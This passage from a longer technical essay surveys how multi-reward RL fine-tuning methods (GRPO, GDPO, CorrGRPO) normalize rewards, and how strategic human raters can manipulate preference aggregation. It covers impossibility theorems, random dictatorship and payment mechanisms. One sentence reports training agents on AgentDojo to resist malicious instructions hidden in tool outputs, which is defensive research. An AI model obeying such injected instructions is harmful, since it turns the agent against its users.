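*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that normalizing the total of several rewards discards information. Suppose two answers can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (with the sample standard deviation). If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now meets both goals. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts to keep the numbers from growing with the number of rewards.

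CorrGRPO, from Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keeps GRPO's numerator and changes the denominator. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so one reward with a large scale can dominate it. In their example, a single reward accounts for 91 per cent of that sum. CorrGRPO puts correlations, which have no units, in place of the covariances:

advantage = (R − mean of R) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

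The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. (All three methods also add a tiny constant where needed to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have raw rewards of 100, 70 and 0 for Ana and 0.6, 1 and 0 for Ben. These rewards show how each method affects people's scales.

| Method | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
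| GRPO | 1.03 | 0.33 | −1.36 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 1.20 | 1.45 | −2.65 |
| CorrGRPO | 23.1 | 7.4 | −30.5 |

GRPO's advantages are almost exactly Ana's z-scores, so Ben has practically no influence. GDPO applies variance normalization over the group and favours B. CorrGRPO favours A because, as Hu and colleagues note, it changes the size of each prompt's update but not its direction. If Ana multiplied her rewards by 10, CorrGRPO's advantages would become about ten times as large, while GRPO's would barely change.

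Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs with the smaller model, accuracy rose from 30.2 per cent under GRPO to 32.8 under GDPO, and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7. The larger model was 1.7 points more accurate under GDPO. The team also trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. On AIME, a difficult school competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8 per cent before training, 23.1 after GRPO and 29.4 after GDPO. GDPO cut the share of over-long answers from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

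Hu and colleagues compared all three methods on Python programming with Qwen2.5-Coder models, using seven rewards for things such as valid syntax, passing tests and speed. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
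| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO nearly vanished here except at the largest size. CorrGRPO also did better than GRPO in tool calling, where it raised fully correct calls by Qwen2.5-7B from 63.4 to 67.6 per cent. A third task trained agents to finish a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a score combining both goals rose from 60.1 to 89.6 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell slightly, from 80.3 to 79.6, for Qwen3-8B. Across these experiments, no denominator gave the best results in every case.

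### Objectives are not people

Almost all of these rewards represent objectives such as correctness, format, length and security, not stakeholders. A reward function with a large unit dominates the others whether it belongs to Ana or to a syntax checker, but the fairness argument for normalizing may not apply to objectives. Nobody is wronged when formatting counts for less than correctness, and developers may weight objectives however they like. Hu and colleagues give passing the tests a weight of 0.60 and correct format 0.05, and count it as an advantage that their method preserves such weights. Preserving the weights would be a fault if they came from people's arbitrary units.

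The methods also treat agreement differently. Alibaba's replacement rule lowers a reward's weight when it correlates with the others. This is sensible when two checkers measure the same thing, but applied to people, it would reduce the influence of anyone who holds a common opinion. GRPO has a milder version of this problem. When Ana's and Ben's rewards nearly cancel, it scales the small remainder up to full size, so a prompt on which they disagree pushes the model as hard as one on which they agree. GDPO's sum of z-scores keeps the remainder small.

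Equal weights don't produce equal results for objectives either. In the mathematics experiments, the models met the length limit within about 100 steps and initially lost accuracy as a result. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, because meeting the limit was much easier than solving the problems. Training would presumably also satisfy a stakeholder with easily met wishes sooner than the others.

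### Noise that normalization enlarges

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward model's score for an answer as r = f + ε, where f is the answer's true value and ε is noise with variance τ². The variance of r over a group of answers to a prompt is then about Var(f) + τ². Dividing the rewards by the square root of this variance gives them the same spread on every prompt, even when the answers are about equally good and most of the measured difference is noise.

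They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry style reward model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on the creative-writing prompts in another test. It made little difference in mathematics, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong without noise.

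The division has opposite effects in other settings. When Liu and colleagues dropped it from GRPO in the tool-calling task, accuracy stayed near GRPO's level but correct formatting fell to 0 per cent. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. One likely reason is that, without the division, prompts whose answers differed only in format produced updates too small for the model to learn the format.

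When the stakeholders are people, the noise result matters most for raters with weak preferences. Suppose the reward models for two raters both have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, but one rater's true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and the other's 0.1. After variance normalization, both models' rewards have a variance of 1, but real preferences account for 94 per cent of the variance for the first rater and 4 per cent for the second.

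The extreme case is a rater who chooses at random. If this rater compares the same two answers 100 times, they will typically choose x between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, which implies a reward gap of at most about 0.2. Without normalization, this rater would have almost no influence. But with only two answers, normalization turns any nonzero gap into the same pair of scores, so the random rater counts as much as someone whose gap is 4.6.

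Rewards in Bradley-Terry units give little weight to people who choose at random, which is useful, but they give more weight to people who feign certainty. Normalization removes the protection against random choices. Dividing by the standard deviation plus a constant c is a compromise that protects against noise more than against lying. With c = 1, a rater whose rewards have a standard deviation of 2 has one of 0.67 after rescaling, and quadrupling the reported gaps raises that only to 0.89. A rater with a standard deviation of 0.1 has one of 0.09 after rescaling, so mostly noisy preferences still get little weight, but this rater can roughly triple their influence by feigning certainty to the same degree.

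### One scale per prompt or one scale for all

GRPO and GDPO compute their statistics within each prompt, and frozen normalization computes them once over many prompts. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, compared three divisors. All versions subtract the prompt's mean reward and then divide by:

- the standard deviation of that prompt's answers;
- the standard deviation of all answers in the batch;
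- nothing.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on school mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. On the harder problem set, the three versions scored 87.1, 85.3 and 84.2 per cent, averaged over three runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68 per cent of its training problems, they scored 85.9, 85.4 and 86.1 per cent, too close to rank them.

Ge and colleagues explain the gains by optimization, which has nothing to do with anyone's influence. The training objective curves less on prompts whose answers are nearly all right or all wrong, which have a small standard deviation, so the model can safely take larger steps on them. The effect is also small, because with eight right-or-wrong answers per prompt, the divisor can change one prompt's weight relative to another's by at most a factor of 1.5. Stakeholders' rewards have no such limit, so the choice between a local and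 a global divisor can matter far more for them.

Per-prompt normalization rescales each stakeholder's rewards separately on every prompt, while global normalization uses one scale per stakeholder across all prompts. Per-prompt normalization gives stakeholders equal influence on every prompt, so it discards honest differences in how much a prompt matters to them. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about two prompts, each with two possible answers. The first is about a medicine Ana takes, and her preferred answer is better for her by 4 and worse for Ben by 0.4. The second is about Ben's religion, and their numbers are swapped. Per-prompt normalization produces a tie on both prompts. With one scale per person, Ana gets her preferred answer on the medicine and Ben gets his on the religion, and both do better on average than if coin tosses settled the ties.

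A global scale lets raters misreport how much they care about one prompt relative to another. Suppose there are 100 prompts and Ana cares equally about all of them. If she feigns indifference on 99 and puts all her variance into one, the gap between her rewards for that prompt's answers becomes √100 = 10 times as large. Per-prompt normalization prevents this, although she can still lie about the answers within a prompt. It is therefore the better choice when raters have reason to concentrate their influence on a few contested prompts, while a global scale is better when raters are honest and care more about some prompts than others.

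A global scale also has to account for each prompt's zero point, which pairwise labels don't determine. Suppose Ana's rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, but her reward model's average level varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation over all answers would be √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2, and dividing by it would cut her influence to less than a third for reasons unrelated to her preferences. Subtracting each prompt's mean before measuring the overall spread avoids this and preserves the differences in spread between prompts, which her labels do support.

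## Strategic raters and rules that resist them

False reports matter in training a language model only if raters know how the developer uses their labels and care enough about the resulting model to misreport. There is little direct evidence that they do.

### Evidence that people misreport to AI systems

The closest experiments come from neighbouring settings. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. Participants told that the recommendation algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of all participants said that they adjust their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignore content they enjoy so that the platform won't recommend too much of it, which is a form of compression. But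 these users were shaping their own recommendations and didn't have to compete with other people's preferences.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants changed their decisions when they knew that an AI would learn from them, because they wanted to instil particular habits in it. They were more like raters with views about how a model should behave, though again none of them was trying to outvote other people.

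Labels can also misstate preferences without anyone lying. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up while labeling. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Noise on this scale would make a modest number of strategic labels very hard to detect.

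None of this shows raters of a language model misreporting to defeat other raters. Many raters work for pay and may not care which model results. Organised users of a public product, or an interest group that supplies its own labels, would have more reason to misreport. The case for rules that resist manipulation therefore rests mostly on theory about what such groups could achieve.

### What one strategic rater can do

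Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study training on raters' choices between answers (RLHF). They model a rater's reward for an option as a weighted sum of the option's features. Their examples assume that the developer has enough labels to recover each rater's reported weights exactly.

The first pair of examples has two actions, a and b, and two raters. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature but pretends to dislike the second. Rater 2 is honest and has different weights in the two examples.

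| | Action a, features (1/2, 1/2) | Action b, features (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 in the sum example, weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 2 in the max-min example, weights (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The first example uses a method that maximizes the sum of rewards. With honest reports, a wins by 1 to 0.75. After the lie, b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The second example uses MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward. With honest reports, the lowest rewards are 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so a wins. After the lie, they are 0 for a and 0.375 for b, so b wins. In both examples, the lie raises rater 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

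The max-min figure is for a policy that always takes the same action. If the policy can randomize and the method compares expected rewards, the lie makes the policy choose b with probability 4/7. This raises rater 1's expected reward to 0.64, so lying still benefits them, but by less.

A third example shows how much one rater can harm the others. The only limit on a report is a budget for the overall size of its weights. Suppose the budget is 10 and ten raters honestly give the first feature a weight of 1. Action a provides almost exactly one unit of that feature, so each of these raters gets a reward of about 1 from it. An eleventh rater cares only about the second feature. Action b provides 0.01 units of that feature and almost one unit of a third feature, which nobody cares about.

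The eleventh rater lies by putting the whole budget of 10 on the third feature. The reported total is then 9.9995 for b and 9.999 for a, so the method chooses b. The true total falls from about 10 to 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to all of the available welfare.

This lie works because the honest raters used only a tenth of their budgets. If the method first rescaled every rater's weights to the same overall size, a would win by about 10 to 1. Normalization therefore stops the worst of these attacks.

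### The same lies after range normalization

Range normalization also makes rater 1's lie useless in the two-action examples. Whether or not rater 1 is honest, their normalized scores are 0 for a and 1 for b. Rater 2 prefers a in both examples, so their scores are 1 for a and 0 for b. The sum and the minimum both give a tie, and no report from rater 1 can do better than that, except by luck in the tie-break.

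The drawback is that the scores no longer reflect how much anyone cares. In the sum example, b is worth 0.25 more to rater 1 and 0.5 less to rater 2. In the max-min example, rater 2 would lose only 0.125, yet the result is the same. With more raters, adding range-normalized scores for two options amounts to a majority vote. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) notes that this is strategyproof and achieves the highest possible normalized total. Taking the minimum works less well, because one dissenter among a thousand people is enough for a tie.

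The protection disappears as soon as there is a third option. Add an action c with features (0, 1/2) to the max-min example.

| Normalized scores | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With honest reports, a wins under the minimum (0.67 to 0.5) and under the sum (1.67 to 1.5). With the same false weights as before, b wins under both (0.5 to 0.4 and 1.5 to 1.4). Rater 1 has again moved a middling option down the scale, as Ana did with B.

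### The impossibility theorems

If at least three options can win, any strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's favourite always wins. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It assumes that people may have any preferences. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that it covers rules that use full reward functions as well as rules that use rankings, so a different normalization cannot get round it.

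Allowing lotteries slightly widens the set of strategyproof rules. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof lottery rule based on rankings must be a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one person's report, and a duple rule allows only two options to win. For example, drawing a person at random and choosing their favourite is a mixture of unilateral rules, and drawing two options at random and taking a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

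In 1980, Aanund Hylland extended the result to rules that use full reward functions. Hylland proved that such a rule must be a random dictatorship if it is strategyproof and picks an option that is everyone's favourite whenever there is one. A random dictatorship draws a person with fixed probabilities and follows their choice. Nobody has a complete description of the strategyproof rules without that second condition.

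Some of the rules that Hylland's condition excludes do use the strength of preferences. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen build on one by Feige and Tennenholtz, called the quadratic lottery. It draws one voter at random. If that voter scores their middle option at s on the 0 to 1 scale, the rule picks

- the favourite with probability (4 − s²)/6;
- the middle option with probability (1 + 2s)/6;
- the last choice with probability (1 − s)²/6.

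If the voter's true score for the middle option is t and they report s, their expected reward is (4 − s² + t + 2st)/6, which is highest when s = t. Ana therefore does best to report her true score of 0.7. If the rule draws her, her last choice then has a 1.5 per cent chance of being chosen, and that small risk is part of her incentive to report honestly.

Taking the strength of voters' preferences into account can raise their average score substantially. Suppose half the voters score A at 1 and C at 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone scores B at 0.99. A random dictator never picks B and gives voters an average score of 0.5. The quadratic lottery picks B about half the time and gives them an average of 0.74.

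### How much welfare strategyproofness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to prove that a strategyproof training method with k raters may achieve as little as 1/k of the best total reward, however many labels it has. For an example without lotteries, suppose rater 1 is the dictator and scores one option at 1 and another just below 1, while everyone else scores the first near 0 and the second at 1. The dictator's choice gives a total of about 1, and the alternative gives nearly k. With 100 raters, the method gets about 1 per cent of the best total.

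For lotteries, they give each of the k raters a private favourite and add a compromise that everybody scores just below 1. A random dictator never picks the compromise, so the total score is again about 1, while the compromise would total nearly k.

Their proof for lotteries is incomplete because it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention a counterexample, a rule that picks a random rater and tosses a coin between that rater's top two options. This rule is strategyproof, and in the example with the compromise it would get about half the best total. But it would also fail if each rater had two private favourites ranked above the compromise. So the 1/k figure probably holds for rules based on rankings, though it needs a different proof.

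On range-normalized scores, a random dictator's expected total is also at least 1/k of the best possible total. Each of the k raters has a 1/k chance of being picked and getting a full point, so the expected total is at least 1, and no option can total more than k.

These worst cases need many options. With three options and a large electorate, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen combine the quadratic lottery with a random dictator and guarantee more than 66 per cent of the best normalized total. No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 64.1 per cent. Their general rule, for m options, guarantees at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best total, which is only about 1 per cent for 100 options. A committee with a short list could accept these guarantees, but a language model can give an enormous number of answers to a prompt, so training methods have to avoid the theorems by restricting what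 raters can want or what the system can choose.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that restricts both. It has four steps:

1. From each rater's labels, estimate that rater's feature weights.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing for every value within the margins.
4. Choose the policy whose total reward is highest under the least favourable of those medians.

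The method assumes that training can raise or lower each feature independently. It pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if its median weight is negative. Suppose Ana wants more of some feature. If the median weight is already positive, she has nothing to gain. If it is negative, her own positive weight is already above it, so increasing her weight doesn't change the median.

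When the features are tied together, the median can be manipulated. For example, three raters judging the earlier actions a and b might have true weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so a wins by 0.45 to 0.375. The first rater truly prefers b, by 0.75 to 0.7. If this rater reports (1, −1), the second median falls to 0, and b wins by 0.375 to 0.25. Features of real answers are often tied together. For instance, a more thorough answer is usually longer.

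Even under the assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates contain errors. The bound on a rater's gain from lying is proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of pairs each rater labels, and κ measures how poorly those pairs cover the policies that could result. Labelling four times as many pairs halves the bound. What remains is exaggeration. A rater can feign certainty so that the margin of error around a weight does not include zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this never weakens their welfare guarantee, because it only protects the true direction of the preference.

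That guarantee bounds the shortfall in welfare by roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n). If the number of raters grows tenfold, each rater has to label a hundred times as many pairs to keep the second term constant. The first term is supposed to vanish as raters are added, but this requires the median weight to approach the average weight. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40 per cent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the group would do best to have more of the feature. The median is −0.1, so the method provides as little of it as possible, and adding more raters with the same mix of views doesn't change this.

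### Voting query by query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general test for strategyproofness. Each stakeholder must have a menu of outcomes that depends only on other people's reports, and reporting honestly must get them the outcome they like most on that menu. Relative utilitarianism fails this test in the case of Ana and Ben. Ben's scores leave both A and B on Ana's menu, but her honest report gets her B even though she prefers A.

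One family of rules that passes the test holds a separate vote on every choice the deployed system will face. The developer estimates each person's feature weights, works out which of two answers that person would prefer for each query, and discards how strong the preference is. The chance that the system gives an answer must never fall when someone switches to supporting it. Majority voting meets this condition, and so does choosing each answer with probability proportional to its support. Because a person's vote on one query affects only that query, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference.

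Like the median, the rule requires rewards to be weighted sums of known features. The developer must also know roughly which queries will come up, and each query must offer only two answers. If a query has three or more possible answers and raters can have any preferences over them, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again within that query.

The other cost is intensity. Like per-prompt normalization, the rule leaves Ana and Ben tied on both the medicine prompt and the religion prompt.

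Ordinary training on pooled labels is close to this rule under some conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training queries match those in deployment, and each rater always picks the answer they prefer, the trained model benefits people as much as a vote on each query would, with each answer weighted by its share of the labels. A false label then only hurts the rater who gives it.

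Inconsistent raters can gain influence by exaggerating their consistency. A rater who picks an answer 75 per cent of the time moves the pooled share away from an even split half as far as one who always picks it, and a rater who picks it 55 per cent of the time moves it a tenth as far. Always picking it can therefore double the first rater's influence and multiply the second's by ten. It is debatable whether this is a lie, since the rater is only choosing the preferred answer every time. If a developer told all raters to do so, the incentive to exaggerate would disappear, but so would any information their inconsistency gave about how strongly they preferred an answer.

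The result also depends on how the system uses the fitted rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model gives each answer with the fitted probability. If the system instead always gives the answer with the highest pooled reward, the answer with the highest Borda score wins, and burying works again. Suppose Ana and Ben each label every pair of A, B and C once. With honest labels, A and B each win three of their four comparisons and tie. If Ana falsely labels C as better than B, B wins only two, and the system chooses A.

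### Random dictatorship and what it costs

A random dictatorship draws one person for each query and gives the answer that person would prefer. The probabilities of drawing each person have to be fixed before anyone reports, so that no report can change them. Random dictatorship is a special case of voting query by query, in which each answer's chance equals its support. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the developer does not need to store a separate model for each person, because a single model that randomizes between answers can match each person's expected benefit under the random draw, exactly or to any desired accuracy.

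Suppose one person prefers answer x by 10 and nine people prefer y by 1 each. The total favours x, but a random dictatorship picks y nine times out of ten, so a coin toss would do better on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of the best possible welfare a random dictatorship achieves can be arbitrarily small.

They also measured the loss on people's real choices in four areas: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem, and which answer from a language model is better. The last dataset covered 2,387 annotators. The researchers fitted feature weights to each person's choices and measured welfare as the gain over choosing between the two options at random. They compared a random dictatorship that gives everyone the same chance of being chosen with the policy that maximizes the sum of fitted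 rewards.

| Choices about | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average margin between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer (a margin of 60 points) and everyone cares equally, a random dictator achieves only 60 per cent of the possible gain over a coin toss. A majority vote is just as strategyproof and achieves all of it, but a random dictator gives the minority a share of the decisions. The loss from using a random dictator is smaller where people agree more, because the rule chooses the minority's answer in proportion to the minority's size.

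These losses are far from the worst case, but some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. The fitted weights for the trolley problems predicted only 60 per cent of held-out choices, compared with about 75 per cent for language-model answers. The benchmark also adds up fitted rewards, which treats raters who choose more consistently as if they cared more. Every rater in the tests is honest, so the table shows how much welfare is lost by removing the incentive to lie, but not how much would be lost to lying under another rule.

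### Partial defences

A developer who wants to keep using the intensity of preferences can still prevent some kinds of manipulation. The simplest measure is to fix the option set without input from stakeholders, so that they cannot change each other's weights by proposing options such as D or near-duplicates of B. This does not prevent any lies about the listed options.

Another defence is to fix the scale with anchor options, for example by setting C at 0 and A at 1 for everybody. Adding an option then changes no one's scale. But anchors alone make other lies more damaging, because scores for the remaining options have no upper or lower limit. Ana honestly scores B at 0.7 and Ben scores it at 1.67, so B beats A by 2.37 to 2. If Ana instead scores B at −10, its total falls to −8.33. Under range normalization, the most she could do was push B to the bottom of the scale. A cut-off on extreme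 scores limits the damage, but strategic raters will then report scores at the cut-off.

Frozen means and standard deviations from a reference set have a similar weakness. A rater who recognises the reference answers can pretend to be almost indifferent between them. If this cuts the rater's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, every later preference counts ten times as much. Mixing the reference answers with ordinary ones helps, because raters then cannot tell which labels set their scale. Anchors and reference sets work best when something other than the rater's own report measures the distance between the anchors, as travel time does in the clinic example.

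Raters who can't see other people's reports can't bury options as precisely. When the group adds scores, secrecy can make honesty the best strategy under variance normalization, but under range normalization it only reduces the gain from lying. Secrecy helps little at p = 0 or below, because a rater can veto an option without knowing other people's scores. Raters can also guess what most people think, and when a developer releases a series of models, they can infer from each release roughly how the previous vote came out.

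Payments can make honest reporting each person's best strategy while still taking into account how strongly people prefer an option. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism charges each person for the loss their participation causes others. Suppose Ana would pay 30 dollars to have A instead of B, and Ben would pay 40 to have B. B wins, and Ben pays 30. If Ana falsely claims 50, A wins, but she pays 40 for something worth 30 to her. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that such mechanisms maximize total value exactly.

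The mechanism measures preferences in dollars, as quadratic voting with money does, so a rich person's preferences count for more. It is also open to collusion. If Ana and a friend each claim that A is worth 1,000 dollars to them, removing either claim would not change the result, so neither pays anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical for training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two other payment schemes, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people for truthful answers when nobody can check them. Both compare each person's answer with other people's answers or with predictions of them. Such payments can discourage careless labelling, but they suit raters who have no stake in the decision, because someone who cares about the outcome may give up the bonus.

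A developer could also learn over time which raters deserve more weight. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) observes that existing methods of this kind largely assume honest workers. A strategic rater could gain weight by answering honestly on prompts they don't care about, then use that weight to lie more effectively on a prompt they do care about.

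Designers can also train a rule to resist lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews auctions run by neural networks, whose training includes a penalty for regret, the most that any bidder could gain by a false bid. Designers don't need a formula for a strategyproof rule, and they can decide how much regret to tolerate. But the training program has to search for the best false bid, and if it misses that bid, the auction can appear to reward honesty when a bidder could still gain by lying.
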